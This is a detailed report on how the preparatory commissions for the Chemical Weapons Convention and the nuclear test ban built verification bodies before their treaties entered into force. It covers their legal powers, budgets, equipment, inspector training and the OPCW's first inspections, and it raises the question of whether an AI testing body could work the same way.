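# Preparatory commissions: how verification bodies work before their treaty is in force, and whether an AI testing body could do the same

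## What is a preparatory commission, and why create one before a treaty is in force?

A preparatory commission is a temporary international body through which states that have signed a treaty prepare for it to enter into force. It hires staff, buys equipment and drafts rulebooks for a permanent organization. If the treaty enters into force, the commission hands everything over to that organization and dissolves. Two commissions founded in the 1990s have done this on a large scale for verification, the work of gathering and judging evidence on whether states keep a treaty's rules. The commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was replaced in 1997 by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 is still working in Vienna after thirty years because that treaty is not in force.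 The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, exists only as this commission.

*The preparatory commission*, a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the diplomats who negotiated the CWC to architects and the new commission to the construction crew. The comparison is fair, except that the commission starts work before the treaty binds the states that signed it.

### What the two treaties ban

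The CWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they have. The fact sheet *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the convention permits, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. States declare their weapons and the relevant factories to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit them. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which the suspected state may not refuse.

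The rule in the CTBT is simpler. Article I prohibits parties from carrying out a nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion" (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). Most of the difficulty lies in detection. The treaty therefore provides for an International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories that detects shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive traces in the air. The International Data Centre in Vienna processes the stations' data and sends both data and analysis to the signatories. If something looks suspicious, states can ask one another for an explanation and can also request an on-site inspection, in which international inspectors visit a state's territory to establish whether a violation took place.

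### From signature to entry into force

Neither ban took effect when governments signed it. By signing, a state formally endorses a treaty's text. Where the text also requires ratification, as both of these do, signature "does not establish consent to be bound", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

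Ratification is the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound by a treaty, according to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, British edition, 1980), which sets out the general rules on treaties. A government often needs its parliament's approval first and may have to pass new domestic laws. It then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, who for both the CWC and the CTBT is the UN Secretary-General.

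Even after states ratify a treaty, it may not bind any of them. It becomes binding only when it enters into force, which depends on conditions in its text. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified is a "contracting State" and becomes a "party" only when the treaty is in force for it. The CTBT has 178 ratifications, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, but no parties, because it has not entered into force.

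The two treaties have different conditions for entry into force, which explains much of the difference in their histories. According to *Article XXI Entry into Force* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the CWC enters into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, whichever states have ratified, and no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The CTBT has the same 180-day and two-year minimums, but all 44 states listed by name in its Annex 2 must ratify it. These states were members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, had taken part in its 1996 session, and appeared in the IAEA's published lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

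If one state stays out of a treaty like the CWC, another can take its place in the count of ratifications. Each of the 44 Annex 2 states, by contrast, has a veto over the test ban's entry into force. The negotiators knew this, and *Article XIV*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes the choice of states as one of the most contentious issues in the talks. It says the formula included all five acknowledged nuclear-weapon states, plus the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that others believed to have a nuclear weapons capability. A test ban without those eight would have left out the states most likely to test, but requiring them all to ratify let any one of them keep the ban from binding the rest.

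Governments signed the CWC much faster than they ratified it. Stock's SIPRI chapter, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, records 154 signatures by 10 December 1993, eleven months after the convention opened for signature. By the end of that year, only Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden had ratified it. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The text would have allowed entry into force in January 1995 if governments had ratified sooner.

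The CTBT could have entered into force on 24 September 1998 at the earliest, if all 44 states whose ratification it requires had ratified by 28 March of that year. Nine of them have still not ratified, according to the CTBTO's *Article XIV Conferences*. If the treaty is not in force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified can meet to look for ways to speed up the remaining ratifications, and they have done so every two years since 1999. FAS points out that such a conference has no authority to waive the ratification requirement.

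### Why verification cannot wait

A long gap between signature and entry into force is a nuisance for a treaty that only forbids something, but a practical problem for one with inspectors. Their work begins as soon as the treaty is in force, and the means to do it take years to build.

The CWC, for example, set tight deadlines. By SIPRI's account, all activity at chemical weapons production plants had to stop on entry into force, and states had to close the plants within 90 days. Within 30 days, each party had to declare all its chemical weapons and related facilities, with their precise locations and the quantities of chemicals. Those declarations became the basis for inspections. So within a month of entry into force, the OPCW needed secure computers for some of its members' most sensitive military information, staff who could read it, and inspectors ready to travel.

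The OPCW's governing body, the conference of its member states, first met on 6 May 1997, a week after the treaty entered into force, and finished on 23 May, according to the *Report of the First Session of the Conference* (1997). The first declarations were due six days later. If the OPCW had waited for that meeting before hiring anyone, it would have had no staff to handle them.

The CTBT made the practical need a legal one by requiring, in Article IV, that the verification system be "capable of meeting the verification requirements of this Treaty" at entry into force. But the organization responsible for the system also comes into existence only when the treaty enters into force, so another body has to build the stations. According to *The Preparatory Commission*, the CTBTO's account of its own origins, an interim body was needed because the activities were very extensive and had to be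 fully operational from the start.

The same difficulty applies to the rulebooks. At its first session, the conference of CTBT parties must approve operational manuals for each monitoring technology, the data centre and on-site inspections, so the drafts have to be finished before the session begins.

According to FAS, the two-year minimum was partly meant to give the commission time to set up the organization, the monitoring network and the data centre while governments ratified the treaty and passed domestic laws. Two years now looks very optimistic. The CTBTO announced the completion of its underwater sound network, one of four, in June 2017, according to NTI's chronology.

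Signatories pay for this work before they know whether the treaty will take effect because they could not finish it in the 180 days between the last required ratification and entry into force. That is long enough to recruit people, but far too short for more than a hundred governments to agree on what those people should do. The CWC's signatories did leave part of the work until those 180 days, as their budget shows.

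### The parts of a preparatory commission

The two commissions have nearly the same design. The signatories created each one through a resolution separate from the treaty, which gave it a mandate and the legal standing it needed to hire, sign contracts and make agreements. The CWC's signatories adopted their resolution in Paris in January 1993, and the CTBT's signatories adopted the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* in New York in 1996.

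The plenary, a meeting of all signatories, is the commission's highest body. A state becomes a member by signing the treaty and sends one representative. The CTBT plenary should decide by consensus. If that fails, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach consensus. After that, a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance, and a simple majority can decide matters of procedure. The chemical weapons commission grew to 162 members and held sixteen sessions, most of them about a week long. It took every decision by consensus, according to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997).

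Consensus among so many signatories is slow. Stock thought the greatest challenge for the CWC was that a relatively small group of countries and experts had negotiated the convention, but every signatory was now negotiating the details. He also worried that needlessly detailed discussion of procedures could hold up the process. He had a point, since the commission's final report has a whole section on issues it failed to resolve and passed on to the first conference of the parties. The test-ban commission had an even rougher start. Its first session opened on 20 November 1996, and two days later the delegates had to suspend it without agreement on budget, structure or personnel, according to Johnson (1996) in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*.

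Working groups do most of the detailed negotiation. Both commissions gave money, staff rules and legal questions to a Working Group A and verification to a Working Group B. The chemical weapons commission's Working Group B had twenty expert groups, on subjects including analytical chemistry, inspectors' safety, and old and abandoned weapons. The working groups send recommendations to the plenary, which decides whether to adopt them.

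The provisional technical secretariat is the staff, led by an executive secretary whom the plenary appoints. It builds the verification system and runs it day to day. Only nationals of states that have signed the treaty may serve. The test-ban secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997, four months after the failed first session. According to NTI, it now has about 270 people from 70 countries.

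Signatories pay for all this through annual contributions based on the United Nations scale, adjusted for the difference in membership. A CTBT signatory that has not paid in full within 365 days of the bill loses its vote until it pays, unless the commission accepts that the failure was beyond the signatory's control.

The chemical weapons commission split its budget in two to limit the risk of paying for a treaty that might never enter into force. Part I covered the running costs of a small secretariat and came to 115.5 million Dutch guilders over the commission's life. Part II covered the expensive final preparations, and the commission could start spending it only after the 65th ratification was deposited, which set the date of entry into force 180 days later. On the day of that deposit, authorized posts rose from 123 to 229 and a further budget of 30.4 million guilders took effect. This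 approach would not have worked for the CTBT, because nobody could have built its monitoring stations in the last 180 days before entry into force.

The remaining part is when the commission ends, which depends on an event rather than a set date. Under the CTBTO's founding resolution, the commission lasts until the close of the first conference of the parties, which takes over its assets, debts and functions. The chemical weapons commission ended in much this way in May 1997, with a transfer agreement and a liquidator to wind up its affairs. The CTBTO's first conference has not yet taken place, and NTI's profile lists the commission's duration as "Indefinite".

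### Five interim bodies compared

Three other interim arrangements are useful comparisons, though none is quite this type of preparatory commission. The Treaty on Open Skies allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Its signatories practised with trial flights for years before it was in force. The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization did the work of a permanent body under a separate interim agreement while states ratified the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization was meant to prepare an organization that never came into being. Its staff became the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade pact that governments were already applying.

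| Interim arrangement | Start | Entry into force of the main treaty | Length of the interim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory commission for the OPCW | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Preparatory commission for the CTBTO | 19 November 1996 | Not in force | 30 years by December 2026 |
| Open Skies (from signature of the treaty) | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 9 years 9 months |
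| Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization | 6 June 1945 | 4 April 1947 | 1 year 10 months |
| Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization | March 1948 | Never | About 47 years, as the GATT's secretariat, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995 |

Could such an interim body test AI systems by consent, before any binding agreement required governments or companies to accept testing? If so, would states that distrust one another believe its results?

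## What may such a body lawfully do before the treaty binds anyone?

A preparatory commission gets its authority to spend money and sign contracts from its founding resolution, because a treaty that is not in force cannot authorize either. The resolution only requires governments to pay for preparations, so it can take effect as soon as they adopt it, without the ratifications needed for a treaty that will require them to give up weapons or tests and admit inspectors. The commission's powers depend on the wording of the resolution and on what individual governments agree to afterwards.

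### The founding resolutions

Negotiators in Geneva drafted the Paris Resolution, the founding text of the chemical weapons commission, in the summer of 1992. The resolution, which appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), gave the commission "such legal capacity as necessary for the exercise of its functions". An organization with legal capacity, or legal personality, can act in its own name, so it can rent an office or employ a chemist without every member government signing the contract.

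The commission used these powers within a month of its founding. At its first session, on 8–12 February 1993, it created the provisional technical secretariat, appointed Ian Kenyon of the United Kingdom to run it and voted $1,801,397 for the first three months, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993). The United States owed $453,023 of this, and dozens of the smallest contributors owed $181 each. The commission had no financial rules yet, so it used the United Nations' rules.

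The CTBT's signatories copied much of the Paris text in November 1996, including the voting procedure almost word for word. A two-thirds majority can therefore oblige a reluctant signatory to pay its share of a budget, though no commission vote can bind it to the treaty. The signatories went further than the Paris text on legal personality, because paragraph 7 of the CTBTO's founding resolution gives the commission "standing as an international organization" and the power to negotiate and enter into agreements.

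Kenyon and Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics later compared the two texts while drafting a resolution for a biological weapons body that governments never created. In *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission* (2000), they considered the short Paris wording enough for a commission that lasted four years, and the longer wording suited to one that would probably last longer and have operational functions. They also pointed out that the chemical weapons commission, unlike the test-ban commission, had no legal means of acting against members in arrears, and a number of members did not pay.

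The two mandates differ most in their operational functions. The chemical weapons commission could recruit, train, buy equipment and write drafts. The test-ban commission can also run the monitoring stations and the data centre "provisionally as necessary" before their formal commissioning, and spend the signatories' contributions on building and operating them. In *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, Aust, Asada and colleagues (2008) call these "rather unique powers" and trace them to the treaty's requirement that verification be working from the day the treaty enters into force.

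Signatories have to write such powers down. Kenyon and Sims did not expect their biological weapons commission to have any. They thought the resolution would need to include a clear mandate if governments wanted the secretariat even to collect and analyse information that states had already agreed to share as a confidence-building measure.

A preparatory commission's power to draft rules is limited, because a draft binds nobody until the first conference of the parties approves it. The Paris Resolution listed 23 agreements, provisions and guidelines for the OPCW's preparatory commission to prepare, on matters from inspection procedures to the classification of confidential data. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, found that the commission settled ten of them, which the conference then adopted. The OPCW still started inspecting in June 1997 and improvised where it had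 no agreed rule. Some questions that diplomats had debated for years turned out to be fairly easy once inspectors had practical experience.

In February 1994, after the resolution was adopted in Paris, the lower house of the Irish parliament received a motion to approve the terms of the resolution itself (Oireachtas, 1994). Ireland, at least, seems to have treated the resolution as an international commitment in its own right.

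### Rights on particular territory

The commission needs agreements with individual governments to protect its staff from lawsuits in the country where they work and to install seismometers on a state's land, because a resolution among signatories is not enough for either.

The Netherlands made its offer in an annex to the Paris text. Delegates living in The Hague would have privileges similar to those of diplomats. Staff would have immunity from legal proceedings for anything they said, wrote or did in their official capacity, although a victim of a car accident could still sue them. The Dutch also offered a 3,300-square-metre office building, free for up to five years. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW then concluded a headquarters agreement with the Dutch government that set out the Commission's legal status and immunities.

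The test-ban commission needs many more such agreements, because its stations are in some ninety countries. By September 2005 it had concluded 32 formal agreements with host states, of which 25 were in force, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2005). It also worked in states without a formal agreement. Legal arrangements of some kind, in many cases only an interim exchange of letters, covered its activities at 326 of the 337 planned facilities. Six of the 89 host states had no arrangement.

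Once a station agreement is in force, the host state has legal duties to the commission concerning that station, even though the treaty the station is meant to serve does not yet bind anyone.

The commission also had to decide how far it could depart from the treaty's list of stations, which gave some stations the wrong name or an unrealistic location. In 1999 it decided that, before entry into force, it would treat such cases as errors in the text, which the Vienna Convention allows states to correct. Changes for administrative or technical reasons would have to go through the treaty's own procedures, which nobody can use until the treaty is in force.

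### What signature already requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state not to defeat the object and purpose of a treaty it has signed. If the state has not ratified the treaty, this duty lasts until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Once the state has ratified, the duty lasts until the treaty enters into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

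The CTBT's thirty-year wait to enter into force looks like undue delay, so a state that has ratified it could argue under the proviso that its duty has lapsed. But that state also signed the treaty, so it arguably still has the duty that comes with signing. No government seems to have much to gain from arguing that its duty has lapsed.

The scope of the duty is also unclear. A nuclear explosion would obviously defeat the purpose of a test ban, but it is much harder to argue that failing to build a promised monitoring station would.

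### Provisional application and provisional operation

Article 25 goes further by allowing states to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree. During this provisional application, the provisions being applied are binding. A state can normally end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Unlike the Open Skies Treaty, the CTBT has no clause providing for provisional application, though Aust and colleagues include it among their suggestions for the period before entry into force.

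The test-ban commission provisionally operates stations and computers to test them and to practise using them. States that take part do not thereby accept the ban or agree to inspections. If a host state switches off its station, it at most breaks its own agreement with the commission, not the CTBT.

The CTBTO's 2005 account describes the data centre's task before the treaty enters into force as establishing and testing its facilities. The centre's analysts were already producing daily bulletins of seismic and other events, but they formally supplied these to signatories to support the system's development and testing.

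A state can provisionally apply an agreement on a monitoring station without provisionally applying the treaty itself. In 2005 Russia and Senegal were doing this with their station agreements and the CTBT. Provisional application of the agreements gave the commission a legal basis for its work there before they were in force.

### The 2016 statement and Resolution 2310

On 15 September 2016, twenty years after the CTBT opened for signature, the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) came close to stating what their signatures meant. They jointly declared that a nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT", using the wording of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

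Eight days later, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2310* (2016). The resolution "calls upon" all states to refrain from nuclear explosions and "notes" the five powers' statement. It also stresses that national moratoria on testing do not have the permanent, binding effect that the treaty's entry into force would have. It "encourages" states that host monitoring stations to send their data to Vienna "on a testing and provisional basis". This gives provisional operation useful political support but does not oblige any state to send data.

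Even so, the resolution was contentious in Washington. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 37* reported that Republicans in both houses of Congress had filed bills to stop US funding of the commission if the Council imposed a binding duty not to test, or merely affirmed "a purported obligation" on the United States not to act against the treaty's object and purpose.

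Both sides of the later argument could agree that the resolution itself created no new law. *UNSCR 2310 and the CTBT* (2016), from the legal blog Arms Control Law, explains that the Security Council used no mandatory language and did not act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, although some had expected it to. Russia and China had apparently resisted anything stronger. The US State Department's *USA* (2016), a statement welcoming the resolution, likewise says it "does not impose legal prohibitions".

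The dispute is over whether the five powers were describing a duty they already had. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental organizations, holds that they were and that all 187 signatories are legally bound not to test. *Reinforcing International Norms against Nuclear Testing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also relies on Article 18 to argue that signatories have this duty.

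According to the blog Arms Control Law, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention may not bind the United States. The United States is not a party to the convention, so it is bound only if the same rule exists in customary international law, the law that arises from states' consistent practice. The blog found the evidence for this far from clear. Even if the rule is customary, the duty ends when a signatory makes clear that it will not become a party to the treaty, and the Senate's 1999 vote against ratification may have made that clear.

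The argument from the Senate's vote seems the weaker of the two. In a comment on the Arms Control Law post, a reader objects that a state's intention has to be clear to other states, and that a domestic vote is not official notice to them. The 2016 statement supports this objection. In it, the five powers pledged "to strive for the Treaty's early ratification" (CTBTO, 2016), and a government that had already decided to stay out would be unlikely to sign that. A later administration could still withdraw the pledge. Whether Article 18 is customary law is a harder question, and one blogger's survey of the academic commentary is not enough to settle it.

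Whether signatories have a legal duty not to test makes little difference to the commission. They would owe that duty to one another, and it would give the inspectors in Vienna no new right to enter a test site.

### Three groups of powers

Under the CTBT, a state party must request an inspection, and an Executive Council of 51 parties must approve it. The parties themselves then decide whether a violation took place. Until the treaty is in force, there are no parties and no council, so nobody can lawfully order an inspection or rule on its findings.

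A commission's powers therefore fall into three groups, according to whose agreement it needs:

- Available at once, under the founding resolution: hire and train staff, rent offices, build a data centre, and buy and test inspection equipment. The commission can draft manuals and model agreements, and advise governments on ratification if they ask. The test-ban commission must also prepare a report on whether the verification system is ready.
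- Available by consent, under an agreement with the state concerned: build and run monitoring stations on its territory, collect their data, and rehearse inspections there. The state can set conditions or refuse.
- Available only after entry into force: inspect a state that objects, decide whether a state has kept the treaty, and give the drafted manuals legal effect.

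## How did the chemical weapons body get inspectors ready in four years?

From February 1993 to May 1997, the chemical weapons commission prepared people, equipment and rules for inspections that only the OPCW would have the right to carry out. For most of that time nobody knew when the OPCW would exist, so the commission risked either hiring inspectors too early, and having its members pay them to wait, or hiring them too late for the OPCW to meet the convention's first deadlines.

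### A plan with a trigger

The commission's two-part budget followed a plan of work it adopted in autumn 1993. During Phase I, the core staff would draft procedures, choose equipment and set up offices. Phase II would begin when the 65th ratification was deposited, which the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997) calls the "trigger point". Over the next 180 days, the secretariat would grow from 123 posts to 229 and start training inspectors.

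In December 1993 the commission approved 34.4 million guilders for Part I of the 1994 budget and 22 million for Part II. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1993) barred the executive secretary from sending out the bills for Part II before the 65th ratification. That ratification did not come in 1994 or 1995, so the commission reviewed Part II every year. Part II finally took effect in October 1996, at 30.4 million guilders.

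The commission seems to have expected at first to need its inspectors much sooner, since its Part I budgets peaked in 1994. They rose from 15.7 million guilders in 1993 to 34.4 million in 1994, then fell to 27.3 million in 1995 and 24.9 million in 1996. Another 13.2 million for the first months of 1997 brought the total to 115.5 million.

Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1996). That left the commission 180 days before the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The inspector course lasted 20 weeks, so it had to start by 10 December to finish in time. The 148 trainees started in early January, and their course ended on 31 May, about a month after the convention entered into force.

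Even a January start was fast. A few months later, the OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) warned that, in the commission's experience, recruiting trainees takes "a considerable period of time". Office staff were also hard to find quickly. By 11 April the secretariat had filled 175 of its 229 posts. Roughly half of the 106 posts added in Phase II were therefore still empty less than three weeks before the convention entered into force.

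Many members were also slow to pay. On 15 April, 97 of the 162 members still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders for Part II, or 37 per cent of that budget. Few seem to have refused to pay, since by the end of 1997 the OPCW had collected 96 per cent of everything the commission had billed since 1993, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). But late payment does more harm when the money is for six months of rushed preparation. When the OPCW began work, it had to set aside some 11 million guilders for the commission's outstanding obligations, while its own salaries, rent and other fixed costs came to about 5 million a month.

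The trigger spared members the cost of an idle inspectorate, as they wanted, but it left only half a year for nearly all the hiring and training.

### Buying 15,000 pieces of equipment

Equipment did not have to wait for the trigger in the same way. Expert groups from the member states first wrote operational requirements, which described what a device had to do, and then technical specifications. The secretariat checked each item against both before ordering it. Several governments offered to test the major items. By April 1997 the commission had bought about 15,000 items, and the trainees were using three-quarters of them.

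The delegates considered individual pieces of equipment in detail. One plenary session added a team decontamination kit to the list, limited to three units at $1,500 each. Other sessions dealt with sampling kits for munitions, a monitor for heat stress in protective suits, and a portable device for measuring a blood enzyme that nerve agents attack.

The commission had much more trouble with instruments for identifying chemicals. One of these let inspectors check a sealed shell without opening it. It fired neutrons at the shell and used the resulting radiation to identify the elements inside, such as phosphorus, sulphur or arsenic. In December 1996, seven weeks after the trigger, the commission noted that the device still failed "several key requirements".

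Another was a portable gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its component chemicals and identifies them by the masses of their fragments. Because a chemical company would not want inspectors to learn everything in its samples, the instrument had to work in a "blinded" mode, in which the software reports only chemicals relevant to the convention. The software recognises a chemical by comparing its spectrum with a reference spectrum. In May 1997 the OPCW's database had 394 approved mass spectra, which the OPCW estimated covered less than a tenth of the relevant compounds.

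As a result, inspectors took no analytical equipment on any inspection in 1997. When they took samples at weapons sites, they used the inspected state's instruments or watched its staff use them. Relying on those instruments is a weakness in a system meant to check states' own declarations, although having inspectors in the room makes cheating harder.

### The laboratory at Rijswijk

The commission also needed its own laboratory. In December 1993 it decided to keep the laboratory out of the main office building, because the staff would handle toxic material. It planned to have a minimum capability ready by March 1994, but the laboratory did not open until 11 September 1996, in a leased building in Rijswijk, near The Hague. The commission spent about 1.3 million guilders fitting it out, and eleven people worked there and in the equipment store next to it.

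The opening was two and a half years late, but seven weeks before the trigger. If governments had ratified as fast as the convention allowed, the OPCW would have started inspecting without it. Slow ratification frustrated the commission, but in this case it gave the staff time they badly needed.

One small laboratory could not do all the analysis, so the OPCW also planned to send inspection samples to designated laboratories in its member states. To qualify, a laboratory needed a recognised quality assurance system, accreditation from an internationally recognised body, and a good record in proficiency tests.

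In these tests, the organisers add certain chemicals to samples and the laboratories have to identify them within a time limit. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that is not there gets no score, which is a sensible rule, since in a real case this could amount to a false accusation. The results were sobering:

| Official test | Laboratories | Met the criteria for a score | Found all the added chemicals | Reported false positives |
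|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (organised in 1996) | 23 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Third (April–May 1997) | 26 | 19 | 11 | 5 |

By the end of 1997, eight laboratories had passed three tests in a row, and seven of them met every criterion for designation. The third official test did not finish until 28 May 1997, so no laboratory could have had three official results when the convention entered into force.

The commission should probably have started testing sooner, because a requirement for repeated success takes time to meet however much money is available. But the tests did show nine laboratories that they were reporting chemicals that were not in the samples. This happened before anyone depended on the results, so the errors harmed no government.

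### Training the inspectors

The commission approved the course in December 1993, more than three years before the trainees arrived. Governments could teach parts of it, and the commission drew up guidelines for certifying the courses they offered. The last of the three modules consisted of trial inspections at sites provided by China, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Japan, Romania and Slovakia.

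The trainees were already experienced. For its second course, the OPCW wanted munitions specialists with at least six years of practical work on explosives and weapons, and some experience of handling chemical agents. Industry specialists needed at least six years of hands-on work in chemical plants, and time in management or sales did not count. Trainees received 75 per cent of the base salary for their grade.

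In December 1996, the commission discussed whether a government that offered a training site could turn away trainees of certain nationalities. Ian Kenyon, the executive secretary, pointed out that the convention lets a state reject individual inspectors without giving reasons. He saw a direct parallel with individual trainees, but hoped to avoid refusals by having enough sites to choose from. The commission insisted on equal treatment. It told him not to sign any agreement that listed countries whose nationals could not train, and to show the members every training agreement he made.

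Timing caused a more serious problem. The United States was already destroying chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors had to monitor the destruction. In May 1997, 32 trainees left the course after the second module to prepare for duty there. They missed the trial inspections, so some of the first inspectors on duty had not finished their training.

Ratification also affected whom the OPCW could hire. Of the 146 trainees on the course in May, 25 came from states that had signed the convention but not ratified it. The commission could train them because its members were signatories, but the OPCW's members are the states that have ratified. It recruited 111 graduates from ratifying states immediately, but only 14 of the 24 graduates from other states by the end of the year. For the second course, it accepted only citizens of states that had ratified before training began.

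The first course eventually produced 122 inspectors and 4 inspection assistants, according to the OPCW (1998). The second started in January 1998 with 79 trainees, chosen from up to 1,500 applications.

### Sixty-three unresolved items

The commission's final report lists 63 numbered items on which its members had not agreed. Some were basic to running an organization, such as the staff regulations, the 1997 budget and the rules of procedure for the first conference. Others concerned the convention's meaning, including what exactly counts as a chemical weapon, who should pay for verification at weapons sites, and what to do about plants that process castor beans, which contain the poison ricin.

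The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide such questions, but the commission never used this power. Avoiding votes was probably wise, because a vote would have produced only a draft, which the losing governments could have reopened at the first conference. But without votes, any member could keep a question open for as long as it liked, and for four years the members had little reason to hurry.

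Many of the open questions were settled soon after the convention came into force. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that the first conference approved most of the commission's drafts without much trouble. Before it closed on 23 May 1997, the conference also adopted a budget and a list of approved inspection equipment, both of which the commission had left unresolved in April.

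Other issues took until December to settle. The first conference appointed facilitators to hold informal consultations on them, and the second conference considered the results. It adopted decisions on the meaning of "production" and on how states should report national totals for certain chemicals, and it agreed the terms of reference of the OPCW's scientific advisory board.

A few issues were still open at the end of 1997, including who pays for verifying chemical weapons and the guidelines for judging whether weapons made between 1925 and 1946 were still usable. The Paris Resolution had assigned those guidelines to the commission in January 1993, and they remained unfinished after nearly five years of talks.

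For just as long, the commission's list had included procedures for reporting on national programmes to protect against chemical weapons. Without these procedures, each state had to decide for itself what to report and when, and only the Czech Republic, France and Sweden reported anything in 1997.

### Handing over

The commission could not become the OPCW, because the OPCW was a separate legal body with a different membership. The commission therefore transferred its property, debts, contracts, records and functions to the OPCW under a document called the Transfer Protocol. A working group approved the draft in February 1997, and no member objected to the attached letters in the short period the group allowed.

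The new director-general chose which of the commission's staff to recruit, and the protocol carried over the benefits those people had already earned. The commission extended Kenyon's appointment until a month after his successor took office, so that someone would be in charge throughout. The Acronym Institute reported that the conference appointed that successor, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, on 13 May.

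The convention entered into force a week before the first conference met, which also left a short legal gap. The commission asked the Netherlands to apply the draft headquarters agreement provisionally from 29 April until the conference could approve it.

The commission needed a similar arrangement for the new headquarters. In March 1996 it signed a preliminary 15-year lease that would take effect only if the OPCW's members confirmed it. Construction went ahead, and Bustani signed the lease on 23 May 1997.

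The commission tried out some of the OPCW's rules before handing them over. It adopted a draft confidentiality policy and draft health and safety regulations, then applied both to its own work. The conference adopted the confidentiality policy at its first session. It also confirmed the commission's proposal for 480 staff and inspectors by the end of 1998, according to the Arms Control Association. The OPCW had 350 by the end of 1997.

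### The first inspections

The first inspection began on 1 June 1997, 33 days after the convention entered into force, at an American plant that was destroying chemical weapons. By the end of the year, inspectors had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 states. The convention allowed only six months for the first inspections of weapons facilities. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997) calls this requirement "extremely onerous". Bustani, the Director-General, said the OPCW had largely met it.

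This is good evidence that the preparation worked. The body did not exist in April, but in June it could send trained teams around the world, and it had no serious accidents that year. The teams rated the inspected state's cooperation as above average in more than 90 per cent of inspections.

In 37 inspections, the host restricted the use of approved equipment, which made the work slower and harder. Inspectors sometimes could not confirm the amount or identity of the chemicals a state had declared. They also found undeclared buildings and parts of equipment inside declared sites.

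The lack of analytical instruments was probably less of a problem than it could have been, because inspectors spent 92 per cent of their time on chemical weapons and related sites, nearly all of which states had declared themselves. No state requested a challenge inspection in 1997. Such an inspection of a state that denied having any weapons would have been much harder, and the inspectors would probably have had to rely on that state's own instruments.

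The inspectors also depended heavily on the United States, where they spent 77 per cent of their time. If it had stayed out of the treaty, the OPCW would have had a trained inspectorate with little to inspect. In December 1996 neither the United States nor Russia had ratified, and the commission was worried enough to ask Kenyon for a paper on possible scenarios. Russia did not join until December 1997.

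Governments were less ready than the inspectors. Only 31 of the 87 states that owed a declaration within 30 days submitted one on time, and many declarations were incomplete. By the end of the year, 32 of the 105 members still had not submitted one.

The secretariat also had trouble handling the declarations it did receive. It had planned to store them in an electronic system and had set its staffing levels on that basis. The system was in place when the convention entered into force, but experts from five member states audited its security and recommended improvements. The OPCW decided not to load any declarations until the improvements were made, so staff handled them on paper and worked long hours at the photocopier.

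The planners had also guessed badly about how much there would be to inspect. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with the fewest peaceful uses, while industry uses many of the chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3. The first OPCW budget assumed far more industrial sites than states went on to declare:

| Type of industrial site | Assumed in the 1997 budget | Declared by the end of 1997 |
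|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 950 | 265 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 1,500 | 394 |
| Other organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 |

Missing declarations explain some of the difference, though member states disagreed about how much. For weapons, however, the commission's estimate was too low. It had planned for three states, including Russia, to declare chemical weapons, but by December 1997, before Russia had joined, eight states had declared either weapons or past production.

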